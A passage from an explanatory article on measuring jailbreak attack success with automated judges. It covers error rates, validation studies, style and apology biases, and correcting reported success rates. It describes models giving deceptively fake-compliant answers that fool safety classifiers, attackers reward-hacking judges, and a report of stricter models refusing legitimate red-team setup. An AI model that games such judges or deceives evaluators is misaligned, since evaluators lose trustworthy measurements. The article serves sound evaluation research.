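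Cut-offs for graded scores vary. *TRAP* uses 7 out of 10 for its main judge. JADES, another judge in Mu's comparison, breaks the request into weighted sub-questions, scores the response on each, and counts a total of 0.25 out of 1 as at least a partial success. Researchers can avoid a cut-off by reporting the average score, but an average of 0.5 could mean that half the responses were complete answers or that every response was half an answer.

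### Precision, recall and agreement beyond chance

To find out whether a judge applies its criterion correctly, researchers compare its verdicts with human labels. Gao (2026), in *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?*, did this for four judges on 596 responses from the set used to validate the HarmBench classifier. Each response had labels from three people, and Gao took the majority verdict as the standard. For the HarmBench classifier, the published rates imply these counts:

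| | People: unsafe | People: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge: unsafe | 263 | 52 | 315 |
| Judge: safe | 7 | 274 | 281 |
| Total | 270 | 326 | 596 |

Precision is the share of the judge's unsafe verdicts that people agree with, here 263 of 315, or 83.5%. When precision is low, many of the reported attack successes are false. Recall is the share of unsafe responses that the judge flags, 263 of 270, or 97.4%. Specificity is the share of safe responses that the judge also labels safe, 274 of 326, or 84.0%.

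Raw agreement is the share of all responses on which the judge and people give the same label, 537 of 596 or 90.1%. Some of that would happen by chance. If the judge had handed out its 315 unsafe labels at random, it would have agreed with people on about 49.7% of responses. Cohen's kappa measures how far the observed agreement $p_o$ exceeds the chance level $p_e$, as a share of the largest possible excess:

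$$\kappa=\frac{p_o-p_e}{1-p_e}=\frac{0.901-0.497}{1-0.497}\approx 0.80.$$

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no better than chance.

Raw agreement can make a judge look especially reliable when most attacks fail. In one of Mu's two data sets, people counted only 73 of 330 responses as successes, so a judge that rejected every response would agree with them 77.9% of the time. The JailbreakBench instructions reached 85.5% agreement, but their precision was only 64.7%, meaning that people labeled about 30 of the 85 reported successes as failures. Kappa can also be misleading when nearly all responses have the same label, because chance agreement is then close to 1 and a few disagreements can push kappa close to zero.

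### Validation against expert labels

Gao's other three judges were small general models with a short prompt. The precision and recall in the table are Gao's figures, and the other columns are calculated from them.

| Judge | Precision | Recall | Specificity | Kappa | Responses labelled unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 83.5% | 97.4% | 84.0% | 0.80 | 52.9% |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.0% | 64.8% | 87.4% | 0.53 | 36.2% |
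| Qwen2.5-7B | 94.0% | 17.4% | 99.1% | 0.18 | 8.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 88.9% | 5.9% | 99.4% | 0.06 | 3.0% |

People labelled 45.3% of the 596 responses unsafe. Depending on the judge, the same responses would give a success rate from 3% to 53%. Qwen2.5-3B had high precision, but it flagged only 18 responses and missed 254 unsafe ones.

Gao's evidence is too narrow to support the general conclusion that researchers should prefer trained classifiers to prompted models. The study is a single-author preprint that uses one data set, which was built to validate the HarmBench classifier and may therefore have favored it. The prompted models were small open models with at most about seven billion parameters. Gao did not tune their prompts and acknowledges that the wording may partly explain the models' low recall.

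*HarmBench* (2024) reports 93.2% agreement with human labels for this classifier, about three points above Gao's figure. Gao ran a compressed copy, but its verdicts matched the stored verdicts on 98.7% of responses, so compression can explain at most 1.3 points of the gap. *HarmBench* also provides a second classifier, with 88.6% agreement, for researchers to use while developing attacks, so that they don't tune an attack to the judge that will later score it.

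JailbreakBench gives a different ranking. Chao and colleagues tested six judges on 200 responses to jailbreak prompts and 100 harmless examples that resemble harmful ones. Three experts labelled the jailbreak responses, agreeing about 95% of the time, and their majority verdict served as the standard. The published error rates imply that 110 of the 300 responses (36.7%) were unsafe.

| Judge | Agreement | Recall | Specificity | Responses labelled unsafe |
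|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal phrases | 56.0% | 90.9% | 35.8% | 74.0% |
| Llama Guard | 72.0% | 39.1% | 91.1% | 20.0% |
| HarmBench classifier | 78.3% | 87.3% | 73.2% | 49.0% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 87.7% | 89.1% | 86.8% | 41.0% |
| GPT-4, prompted | 90.3% | 90.9% | 90.0% | 39.7% |
| Llama-3-70B, prompted | 90.7% | 94.5% | 88.4% | 42.0% |

The two large prompted models did best here, and the HarmBench classifier's specificity was about 11 points lower than in Gao's test. Many of its false alarms came from the 100 harmless examples, probably because it checks whether the response carries out the described behaviour, which a helpful answer to a harmless request does. The instructions for Llama-3-70B, by contrast, explicitly exclude harmless requests. This weakness would matter much less in a red-teaming run where every seed prompt is harmful.

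Robey's 2024 thesis, *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, compares six judges with the majority vote of three experts on 100 prompts and responses. Robey is also a lead author on JailbreakBench, so the thesis is not an independent check on it.

Souly and colleagues compared judges' graded scores with human ratings on 1,361 responses from 17 attacks on four targets. They used the median of five people's ratings as the standard. On a scale from 0 to 1, refusal-phrase matching overrated responses by 0.484 on average. Its ranking of attacks against GPT-3.5 Turbo tended to reverse the human ranking, with a correlation of −0.394. The new prompted StrongREJECT judge overrated responses by 0.012 on average, about the same as the existing HarmBench classifier at 0.013.

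Much of this accuracy came from recognising worthless responses. The prompted StrongREJECT judge had an average error of 0.077 over all responses but 0.196 over those that people rated above zero. So it was least accurate on partial answers, which are the reason to use a graded scale.

### Consistency and correctness

A judge that gives the same verdict each time it sees a response is consistent, but not necessarily accurate. A judge that labels every response safe is perfectly consistent, and so is a refusal-phrase matcher. Consistency still matters, because verdicts that vary add noise to every comparison. Chao and colleagues chose Llama-3-70B over GPT-4 partly because GPT-4's verdicts could vary even with a fixed random seed, and because OpenAI could change the model.

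Agreement between different judges has the same limitation, because they may make the same mistakes. In *GuidedBench* (2025), judge models agreed with one another 94.01% of the time, about as often as two human experts did (93.43%). The paper presents this similarity as a sign of reliability. Its direct comparison of the judges with the experts on 700 responses is better evidence. Agreement there ranged from 88.5% to 97.1%, depending on the judge and the expert.

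Disagreement between judges is more informative than agreement, because if they share a criterion, at least one of them must be misapplying it. *MultiBreak* (2026) found that two judges gave success rates about 30% apart on two of its targets. In a separate human check, GPT-4.1-mini raised far fewer false alarms than Llama Guard but agreed with people less often, so it must have missed many more unsafe responses.

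Human labels vary too, especially on more detailed questions. Nine people labelled 40 responses for Maple and colleagues' benchmark. Their reliability was 0.88 on whether a response was a violation, but only 0.54 on legitimization and 0.63 on enablement. Like the judges in *ADVERSA*, people can differ on a score and still agree on the verdict. A single person then labelled the other 819 responses in the validation set, so there is no measure of how often a second person would have disagreed on those.

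### Recent validations

Newer judges have generally done well on simple measures. *Attention-Guided Reward for Reinforcement Learning-based Jailbreak against Large Reasoning Models* (2026) reports 96.0% accuracy and a kappa of 0.92 for GPT-4 on 100 responses. Because the sample is small, the 95% interval for the accuracy runs from about 90% to 98%. The three human labellers agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that the sample had few borderline cases. *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), a study of attacks on web-browsing agents, found 90.66% raw agreement on attack success across 1,584 runs, but this figure does not show how the disagreements split between false alarms and misses.

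That balance can be poor even when agreement is high. *AI Security Leaderboard* combined three automated evaluators and checked them on 600 attempts, many of them against Grok 4.3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The evaluators agreed with human labels 89.0% of the time but missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. The researchers re-examined every disagreement between the evaluators and people but did not do the same for the agreements. This kind of review can raise measured agreement but never lower it, so it matters whether a reported figure was calculated before or after the review.

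*ATTCK-R* tested three prompted judges on 279 multi-turn conversations. Their F1 scores (the harmonic mean of precision and recall) were 86% for GPT-OSS-20B, 66% for GPT-4o-mini and 62% for Qwen-3-8B. GPT-4o-mini is also the model used in the prompted StrongREJECT judge, which did well on single responses. The two tests used different measures, but they suggest that a judge's accuracy depends on its instructions and the kind of response as well as on the model.

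Mu ran five of the six judges on the same 27-billion-parameter model to isolate the effect of their instructions, and ran the HarmBench classifier as released. On 400 responses from the first data set, JADES agreed with people 92.3% of the time, StrongREJECT 89.5% and the HarmBench classifier 88.3%. JADES also came first on the second data set. That result is more persuasive because the same researchers created JADES and the first data set, and may have built the same idea of success into both. Mu suggests that breaking the judgement into smaller parts helps, but JailbreakRadar also uses several criteria and did noticeably worse, so the choice of parts must matter as well.

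The validation results for the MLCommons benchmark are among the least favorable. Maple and colleagues' judge first checks for a refusal, decodes any disguised text, and then scores legitimization and enablement separately. It still missed 16.4% of the responses that people called violations and flagged 37.9% of those that people called safe. Maple and colleagues consider the judge stable enough to compare models, but acknowledge that its errors may differ between targets. If they do, using the same judge for every model would not make the comparison fair.

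The 37.9% false-alarm rate also does not fit the benchmark's own results. At that rate, a target that never gave an unsafe response would still appear to fail 37.9% of the time, yet the judge labelled only 18.65% of all responses unsafe under attack and 11.08% without an attack. It must have raised false alarms less often in the benchmark than in the validation set, perhaps because the benchmark's eight targets gave more plain refusals, which are easy to label. An error rate measured on one set of responses can therefore be badly wrong for another, even within a single study.

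## Why judges fail on adversarial responses

Researchers validate a judge on one set of responses and then use it on another, with different targets, attacks and topics. This difference, called a distribution shift, is large in red-teaming because attacks are meant to make the target respond in ways it normally wouldn't. A judge that learned to recognise harm in fluent, cooperative answers then has to assess garbled text, partial refusals and instructions written as a short story.

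*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) tests how much this matters and concludes that judges in adversarial evaluations perform "on average only slightly better than a random coin-flip". That seems inconsistent with the agreement of around 90% in several of the validation studies, but much of the gap may come from which responses each study used.

### The coin-flip study

Researchers from the Technical University of Munich and the Montreal institute Mila randomly selected 100 of HarmBench's 400 requests. They attacked four open-weight models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen-3-32B, and the 1-billion and 27-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 3. They chose attacks that vary in how much they depend on a judge.

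| Attack | How it works | Role of the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | Sends the unmodified request repeatedly | None |
| GCG | Searches for added text that makes a compliant opening likely | None |
| PAIR | An attacker model revises the request after each reply | Unclear |
| Best-of-N | Sends many randomly altered copies and keeps the most harmful reply | Picks the reply |
| GCG-REINFORCE | Runs the GCG search with the judge's verdict as feedback | Guides the search |

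The paper lists PAIR among the attacks that work without a judge's feedback, but also describes PAIR as refining prompts with feedback from a safety judge. PAIR is therefore a poor control for the effect of using a judge.

People then scored 6,642 responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), with 3 or more counting as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. They reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments and found 95% agreement on whether a response was harmful. The labels measure compliance, so malicious code counts as harmful even if it would never run.

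The researchers tested four judges, which were Aegis-Guard, JailJudge, Llama Guard 3 and the HarmBench classifier. For the main comparison, they kept 2,746 responses, half of them harmful, so that guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to the paper's text and 53% according to a caption. Accuracy varied by topic and by combination of attack and target model. On direct prompting, the HarmBench classifier was right about 45% of Llama-3.1-8B's responses and 58% of those from the larger Gemma.

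A badly placed cut-off can make a good judge look inaccurate, so the study also reports the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The curve plots the share of harmful responses a judge flags against the share of harmless ones it flags, at every cut-off. The area under it equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful response gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one. A perfect judge has an AUROC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

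On Llama-3.1-8B's responses, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 for GCG-REINFORCE to 0.64 for plain GCG, so no cut-off would have made it accurate. This is consistent with judge-guided attacks producing responses that are harder to judge, although the result covers only one judge and one target.

### What the sample leaves out

The labellers saw only responses that the fine-tuned StrongREJECT judge had already scored above 0.5. This filter was practical because Best-of-N alone makes up to 10,000 attempts at each request, and most attack attempts end in a refusal or something irrelevant. But it means the accuracy figures apply only to responses that scored above 0.5.

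Suppose a run produces 1,000 responses, and a judge correctly labels all 900 plain refusals but only 55 of the 100 responses that StrongREJECT flags. Its accuracy is 55% on the flagged responses and 95.5% on the whole run. The same judge could therefore score close to chance in this study and very well on a validation set full of easy refusals.

The filter also makes the test harder for any judge that resembles StrongREJECT. StrongREJECT had already misclassified every harmless response in the sample as harmful, and a similar judge might well make the same mistakes. The study cannot measure any judge's recall over all responses, because harmful responses that StrongREJECT missed never reached the labellers.

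The headline is too broad because it describes how judges perform on an artificially balanced set of responses that another judge had flagged, and it understates their accuracy on ordinary traffic. But an attack success rate counts only flagged responses, so mistakes among them matter a great deal.

Most worryingly, of the 6,642 responses that StrongREJECT had flagged as harmful, people judged 5,205, about 78%, to be harmless. The paper gives this share as 22% and gives the 1,437 harmful responses as 78%. The percentages must be the wrong way round, because the paper also says that the counts fall from score 1 to score 5, and if they do, the harmful scores of 3 to 5 cannot make up more than 60% of the sample.

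The 22% precision depends on how many responses the researchers labelled from each attack, so it isn't a general estimate for StrongREJECT. A stricter human standard is unlikely to explain the low precision, because the labellers accepted help that was wrong, while StrongREJECT's criteria call for specific and convincing help.

The filter weakens another of the study's conclusions, that optimising an attack does not make responses more harmful. Human ratings stayed roughly flat as the attacks progressed, but only among responses that StrongREJECT had flagged. An attack that turned more refusals into compliance as it progressed could produce the same flat ratings, because the filter excluded refusals from the sample. The paper acknowledges that the filter probably raised the harmfulness of the earliest responses.

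### Style, apologies and empty threats

Researchers can test whether judges react to how a response is written by changing its style and keeping its content. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 of the JailbreakBench validation responses, half of them unsafe, and had a language model rewrite each as a bulleted list, a news report and a story. A person who labelled the rewritten versions without seeing the judges' verdicts agreed almost perfectly with the original labels. The table shows the share of unsafe responses that each judge missed.

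| Judge | Original | Bullet points | News | Story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 12% | 14% | 24% | 36% |
| ShieldGemma | 50% | 48% | 52% | 70% |
| WildGuard | 2% | 2% | 2% | 12% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 4% | 2% | 4% | 2% |

The rise from 12% to 36% is only 12 extra misses, since there were just 50 unsafe responses, but it is enough to distort a success rate. The HarmBench classifier flagged 55 of the 100 original responses and 39 of the stories, although 50 were unsafe in both cases. An attack that elicits answers as stories could therefore look much weaker than it is. Llama Guard 3 missed no more unsafe responses when they were written as stories, but it raised more false alarms.

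Apologies can mislead judges because safety-trained models often apologise when they refuse. If most of the safe responses in a validation set contain "I'm sorry", a judge can agree closely with people just by noticing apologies. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this on 11 judge models from 2024 and earlier. They gave each judge two copies of the same response, one of which began with an apology, and asked which was safer. The right answer was a tie. GPT-4 Turbo favoured the apologetic copy almost every time, with a net preference of 97%. Cohere's Command R preferred the other copy, and its larger sibling Command R Plus was nearly unaffected. (Both researchers work at Cohere.)

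The widely quoted 98% figure for the effect of an apology comes from this artificial test. When the judges compared responses from two different models, adding an apology to one model's responses changed its win rate by at most 15 percentage points. The order of the two responses mattered more, with shifts of up to 29 points. Red-teaming judges usually score one response at a time, so the order effect doesn't apply to them and the apology effect may differ in size.

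Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant also found that how often a judge agreed with people did not predict how well it resisted such surface features. Larger models agreed with people more often but were not consistently more robust. Deliberate changes can have a bigger effect. Gao found that adding harmless framing to an unchanged harmful answer flipped the prompted judges' verdicts in 57% to 100% of cases.

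These errors make attacks look less successful. Other errors make useless answers look like successful attacks, as when the bookshop's chatbot blames the butler. A model might even give such answers on purpose, and to a judge this dishonesty looks the same as real compliance. *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* (Panfilov, Kortukov et al., 2025), cited in *A Coin Flip for Safety*, identifies deceptive responses of this kind that fool safety classifiers.

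The coin-flip study's labels do not measure this problem, because its labellers counted a false but compliant answer as harmful. An invented recipe would therefore usually count as a true success. A criterion based on usefulness would have lowered StrongREJECT's precision further.

Some false successes come from using the wrong kind of classifier. If an attack makes the target repeat the request inside code, a guard model such as Llama Guard may flag the exchange even though the target added nothing harmful. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) found that using a guard's verdicts inflated apparent success on code and encoding attacks by 41–68%, and rescored every result with a judge that checks whether the target completed the request.

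### When the judge also guides the attack

In many pipelines the judge selects attacks as well as scoring results, so the mistakes that reach the results are no longer a random sample. For example, best-of-N keeps the reply that the judge scores as most harmful. If none of the replies is really harmful, it keeps the one whose harmfulness the judge overestimates most.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* opens with an example in which Best-of-N has the highest reported success rate of all the attacks. Multiplying each attack's rate by the judge's precision on that attack gives Best-of-N the lowest rate. Much of its apparent advantage came from finding responses that the judge wrongly counted as successful attacks.

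*Escaping Alignment* (2026) repeatedly sampled a small Qwen model on altered versions of 400 prompts, producing 12 million responses, then rescored them with a second judge. The success rate per response was 4.4%, 0.3% or 0.12%, depending on the labelling rule. On the 20 hardest prompts, almost all of one judge's apparent jailbreaks were false positives.

Reinforcement learning can amplify a judge's errors because it trains the attacker on the judge's verdicts. Suppose an attacker has two approaches. The first gets a harmful response on 10% of attempts. The second never does, but on 30% of attempts the judge mistakes the target's rambling reply for a harmful one. Assume that the judge makes no other mistakes. If the attacker uses each approach equally often, the reported success rate is 20% and the true rate is 5%. The second approach earns a reward three times as often, so training favours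 it. Once the attacker uses it for 90% of attempts, the reported rate has risen to 28% and the true rate has fallen to 1%.

Researchers call this reward hacking, where the model learns to score well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. The attacker does not have to intend to deceive the judge, since training reinforces whatever gets rewarded. Reward hacking also makes any earlier validation of the judge out of date. In the example, the share of attempts that are false successes rises from 15% to 27% even though the judge does not change.

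Red-teaming studies have seen signs of this. *Reward Integrity in Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for LLM Guardrail Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that manual checks in early tests confirmed fewer bypasses than the rewards implied, partly because of faults in the evaluation pipeline. *Model-Agnostic Lifelong LLM Safety via Externalized Attack-Defense Co-Evolution* (2026) found that an attacker rewarded only for unsafe verdicts could elicit responses that earned high rewards but had drifted away from the original request. Its remedy was to multiply the judge's reward by a gate:

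$$R=\mathbf{1}[\text{sim}(p,q)>\tau]\;R_{\text{judge}}(q,y).$$

The gate equals 1 if the attack $p$ is similar enough in meaning to the seed $q$, and 0 otherwise. With the gate, an attacker no longer benefits from changing the subject, but the judge can still misjudge an on-topic response.

The cleanest measurements come from outside red-teaming. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (2026) trained models on maths problems with a judge as the only source of reward. Because maths answers are right or wrong, the researchers could count the wrong answers that the judge accepted. They recorded exploitation only when the share of wrong but accepted answers of a particular kind was at least five percentage points above its starting level in two consecutive checks. This kept the judge's initial mistakes from counting as exploitation.

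One experiment used a judge with a deliberate flaw that made it accept every answer without the usual box around the final result. The model began to exploit the flaw at step 150 of training, after the judge had accepted about 300 such answers. In a run where the model had not been seeded with such answers, it produced only five in 76,800 samples and never began to exploit the flaw. A judge's flaw seems to be dangerous only if the model produces answers that trigger it often enough for training to reinforce them. Attackers that try many styles may be more likely to produce such answers often enough.

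Optimisation can exploit a judge without updating any weights. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), an automatic prompt rewriter exploited the judge's preference for certain keywords by filling every explanation with them. The judge was also affected by distribution shift. After tuning on 15 directories of code, it agreed with people 80% of the time, but it agreed with them only 51.9% of the time over the full suite of 54 repositories.

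### Panels of judges and their shared mistakes

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes. *A Coin Flip for Safety* measures how far a panel agrees with a Judge Concordance score. If a share $p$ of the judges calls a response unsafe, the score is

$$S_{JC}=1-H(p),\qquad H(p)=-p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p).$$

$H$ is the entropy of the vote, which measures how divided the judges are. With four judges, a unanimous vote gives a score of 1, a three-to-one vote gives 0.19 and a tie gives 0. The score requires no human labels, but it was a poor guide to accuracy. The judges were almost unanimous and consistently wrong on several of the 100 requests.

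The researchers collected 971 responses on which at most one of the four judges matched the human label, and published them as a test set called JudgeStressTest. To check whether these responses were hard for judges in general, they left each judge out in turn and selected responses using only the other three. Three of the judges had overall accuracies of 51%, 54% and 59%, but between 17% and 30% on responses that the other three judges all got wrong. The researchers take this as evidence that some responses are difficult for any judge.

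A simpler explanation for much of the drop may be that the judges share a leaning towards "unsafe", which could produce most of this pattern without any response being especially hard to judge. If four judges ignored the response and called it unsafe at random 80% of the time, each would be right half the time on a balanced set. But when the other three were all wrong, the fourth would be right only 21% of the time, because nearly all of those responses would be harmless ones that the three had called unsafe. When exactly one of the others was right, the fourth would be right 32% of the time, close to the 34% to 45% that the paper reports. The real judges weren't guessing at random, but if they share a leaning towards "unsafe", a majority vote would not remove it.

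Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant had better results with a panel of judges they chose for their opposing biases. It was less sensitive to apologies and response order than the other panels, but both still affected it. By contrast, averaging the four judges in the coin-flip study did not produce scores that clearly tracked human ratings. A panel of similar safety classifiers may offer little more than a single classifier.

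Using one model as both attacker and judge removes even this limited protection. In *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026) used Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 for both roles in a test of Llama Scout, an open-weight model from Meta. All three work at Dreadnode, a security company that sells a red-teaming agent. An operator described the objectives in ordinary language, and the agent ran 674 attacks on 68 goals in about three hours, with a reported success rate of 85%.

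Dheekonda told Help Net Security (*AI red teaming agents change how LLMs get tested*) that models with stricter safety training sometimes refuse to set up legitimate tests. The article gives this as the reason for using one model as both attacker and judge (it calls the model Kimi 2.5, unlike the paper). This avoids refusals, but the judge probably shares the attacker's criteria for a harmful answer. If the attacker works towards a response that only sounds dangerous, a judge based on the same model may be the least likely to detect this. *ADVERSA* had a related problem because its three targets were also on the panel that judged them.

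The published counts raise a more basic question about the 85%:

| Outcome | Attacks | Share of 674 |
|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak | 401 | 59.5% |
| Partial compliance | 20 | 3.0% |
| Refusal | 253 | 37.5% |

These add up to 62.5%, even with partial compliance included. The 85% matches a different count, 573 "findings" out of 674 attacks. Of these findings, 421 have medium severity or higher, which equals the number of jailbreaks and partial successes combined. The other 152 have low severity and seem to be responses that the same table counts as refusals. If so, the headline figure includes more than a fifth of all attacks as successes even though the target refused.

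The paper acknowledges that automated scorers can overestimate severity, and the software lets a person overrule them. The case study doesn't report how many verdicts anyone reviewed. Help Net Security rightly warns that some findings may come from scoring errors.

### When a judge reverses a ranking

Judge errors make rankings unreliable when the judge's false positive or false negative rate varies across targets or attacks. If both rates are constant, the order usually survives. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two targets each have a true attack success rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but the reported rates are 46% and 60%.

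The equal accuracies hide different kinds of error. If $\alpha$ is the true success rate, the expected reported rate is

$$\text{recall}\times\alpha+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\alpha).$$

The published figures imply a recall of 76% and a specificity of 84% for the first target, and 90% and 70% for the second. If both targets have a true rate of 50%, their reported rates would be 46% and 60%. Suppose instead that the second target is safer, with a true rate of 40%. Its reported rate would be 54%, so it would still look worse than the first. Nguyen and colleagues make the same point about attacks.

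Chouldechova and colleagues cite a study in which two judges often mistook one kind of safe response from Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models. *MT-JailBench* (2026) rescored several multi-turn attacks and counted a success only when three judges agreed. Success rates fell most for the attacks that had relied on permissive yes/no judges, so part of their apparent lead had come from the judging criterion.

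Attack rankings reverse most clearly when researchers compare a judge with people. In the coin-flip study's example, Best-of-N fell from first to last, and Souly and colleagues' refusal-phrase matcher tended to rank attacks on GPT-3.5 Turbo in the opposite order from human raters. Examples of two modern judges ranking the same responses in opposite orders seem to be rarer.

Changing the judge does not always change a ranking. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) compared success rates under two versions of a guardrail test, then had four judges rescore the stored responses from 40 such comparisons. All four agreed every time on which version had the higher success rate, even though their absolute rates differed. For one attack on Gemini 2.0 Flash, the rate fell from 79% to 32% under one judge and from 68% to 21% under a stricter one, a drop of 47 points in both cases. The effect was large, and the comparison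 held the target and attack constant, which probably kept the judge's errors similar on both sides. A five-point difference between two unrelated attacks meets neither of these conditions.

### Ways to catch a judge's mistakes

One safeguard is a held-out judge that plays no part in training or choosing the attacks. *Tree-based Dialogue Reinforced Policy Optimization for Red-Teaming Attacks* (2025) acknowledges the risk of reward hacking and uses a separate GPT-4o judge at test time, along with a human evaluation that largely agreed with the automated scores. If success is high under the training judge but falls sharply under the held-out one, the attacker has probably exploited the first judge. High success under both makes the result more credible, but the two judges may share a weakness, so the human evaluation supports the paper's claim more strongly than the second judge does.

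Another option is to collect several flagged responses for each seed, which *A Coin Flip for Safety* recommends because one is weak evidence that the target has failed. If 22% of flagged responses are harmful and each is an independent draw, the chance that at least one is harmful rises from 22% with one response to 71% with five and 92% with ten. But the draws are unlikely to be independent, because *Escaping Alignment* found that the false-alarm rate depended on the prompt. A seed whose responses the judge often wrongly flags could produce ten false successes in a row, so someone still needs to read a few of them.

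The same researchers also propose using seeds whose responses are easier to judge. Their ReliableBench keeps 41 of the 100 requests and raises average judge accuracy to 70%. Some of this gain is probably luck, because they chose the requests by judge accuracy and then measured accuracy on the same labels. With about 27 responses per request, picking the best 41 would appear to raise accuracy by roughly 4 to 9 points even if all the requests were equally hard. A test set that is easier to judge is also narrower. If judges struggle with subtle propaganda, removing it makes the success rate more accurate but leaves out a kind of harm that a red team may care about.

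Better judges would avoid this trade-off. Lim, Choi and Kim, in *Reliable to Expressive*, propose training judges on many differently worded scoring rules, so that they learn to apply whichever rule they receive instead of memorising one. Rewriting an existing judge's instructions may not be enough. Alloula, Licini and colleagues (2026), in *Safety is Contextual, LLM-Judges Are Not*, tested 13 judges and found that the judges could learn from new information but seldom changed their verdicts when the context or the definition of safety conflicted with what they had already learned.

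For comparisons, Chouldechova and colleagues recommend measuring and reporting the judge's errors separately for each target and attack. This requires human labels for every combination, but the cost is manageable. The coin-flip study had 20 combinations, with at least 105 labelled responses in each. Labelling 2,100 responses would cost about $3,900 at the price Souly and colleagues paid for five labels per response. The sample would have to include responses that the judge called safe, so that the successful attacks it missed could be counted.

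## Estimating the true success rate from an imperfect judge

Human labels show how often a judge is wrong. Researchers can also use them to estimate the success rate that people would have found by reading every response. Epidemiologists have long faced the same problem when estimating how common a disease is from tests that miss some cases and raise false alarms. Recent work on judge models uses their methods.

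### From the true rate to the reported rate

Suppose an attacker makes 10,000 attempts and 500 of the responses are unsafe, so the true success rate per attempt is 5%. Suppose also that the judge has the HarmBench classifier's recall of 97.4% and its specificity of 84%, which follows from Gao's table. The judge flags 487 of the 500 unsafe responses and 1,520 of the 9,500 safe ones. That makes 2,007 apparent successes, a reported rate of about 20%.

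With $p$ for the true rate and $q$ for the expected reported rate, Chouldechova and colleagues' equation is

$$q=\text{recall}\times p+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-p).$$

The judge's correct flags and its false alarms add up to $q$. When few attacks succeed, nearly all responses are safe, so false alarms can outnumber correct flags even if the false-alarm rate is modest.

Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, point out that the two kinds of error cancel at one particular true rate:

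$$p^*=\frac{1-\text{specificity}}{2-\text{recall}-\text{specificity}}.$$

A judge overstates success rates below $p^*$ and understates those above it. For the HarmBench classifier, $p^*$ is 86%, so it overstates the success rate of most attacks. For Qwen2.5-7B, which missed most of the unsafe responses in Gao's test, $p^*$ is about 1%, so it understates the success rate of nearly every attack.

### The Rogan-Gladen estimator

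Solving the equation for $p$ gives an estimator that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published in 1978 for medical screening tests:

$$\hat p=\frac{q+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{recall}+\text{specificity}-1}.$$

In the example it recovers the true rate:

$$\hat p=\frac{0.2007+0.84-1}{0.974+0.84-1}=\frac{0.0407}{0.814}=0.05.$$

The denominator, known as Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for a judge that flags safe and unsafe responses equally often. When the index is 0, the reported rate doesn't depend on the true rate, so no formula can recover the true rate from it. When the index is just above 0, an estimate is possible, but it magnifies any error in the reported rate. An error of one percentage point in the reported rate moves the estimate by 1.2 points when the index is 0.814 and by 10 points when it is 0.1.

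Errors in the specificity figure matter most when attacks rarely succeed. At a true rate of 5%, an error in specificity shifts the estimate about 19 times as far as an equal error in recall. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) derives the ratio between these two effects for a related estimator, and it holds here too. If the researchers in the example had taken the specificity to be 86% instead of 84%, they would have estimated a success rate of 7.3%. The same two-point error in recall would have moved the estimate by only about 0.1 points.

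The formula can also return impossible values: a negative rate when $q$ is below the judge's false-alarm rate, and a rate above 100% when $q$ exceeds its recall. A result slightly below zero may be due to chance, and researchers usually report it as zero. A value far outside the 0–100% range means that the error rates do not apply to the run. For the MLCommons jailbreak benchmark, the judge's validation error rates and the reported rate under attack give an estimated true rate of −42%.

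*Catching One in Five* (2026), a study of agents that handle customer transactions, describes another failure. The judge reported no defects, so the estimator gave zero or less, although people had confirmed 23. The study concludes that a 0% rate from such a judge puts no limit on the true rate without independent human labels. The study's recall figure of about 20% also cannot be used directly in the formula, because it is the share of defect patterns that the judge caught, whereas the reported rate is a share of turns. Similarly, in red-teaming, error rates for single responses cannot correct a success rate per seed, because the units differ.

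### Multiplying by precision

Gao recommends a simpler correction for judges that flag too much, which is to multiply the reported rate by the judge's precision. In the example this gives

$$0.2007\times0.835\approx0.168,$$

or about 17%, more than three times the true rate. The precision of 83.5% comes from a validation set in which people called 45% of the responses unsafe. In the run only 5% are unsafe, and just 487 of the 2,007 flagged responses are real successes, a precision of 24%. Recall and specificity can stay the same when unsafe responses become rarer, because each describes only one kind of response. Precision mixes the two kinds, so it falls.

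The exact relation is

$$p=q\times\frac{\text{precision}}{\text{recall}},$$

and it holds only if precision and recall describe the same data as $q$. With the run's own precision of 24.3%, it returns 5%. With the validation precision it returns 17.2%, so dividing by recall does not rescue the shortcut. On Gao's 596 responses, the exact relation gives 45.3%, the share that people labelled unsafe, while multiplying by precision alone gives 44.1%. The shortcut works well there because the precision was measured on those same responses and recall is close to 1.

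When recall is low, multiplying by precision makes the estimate worse. Qwen2.5-7B flagged 8.4% of the 596 responses, and the correction lowers this to 7.9%, further from 45.3%. Gao acknowledges that the correction does not fix low recall, but still generally recommends that authors report a precision-corrected rate.

*A Coin Flip for Safety* also multiplies by precision, but its procedure is better because it estimates precision from labels on responses to the attacks it studied. If people label a random sample of a run's flagged responses, the product estimates the share of attempts that the judge flagged and people would confirm. The true success rate is at least this share, but labels on flagged responses alone cannot show how much higher it might be.

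### Comparing two targets

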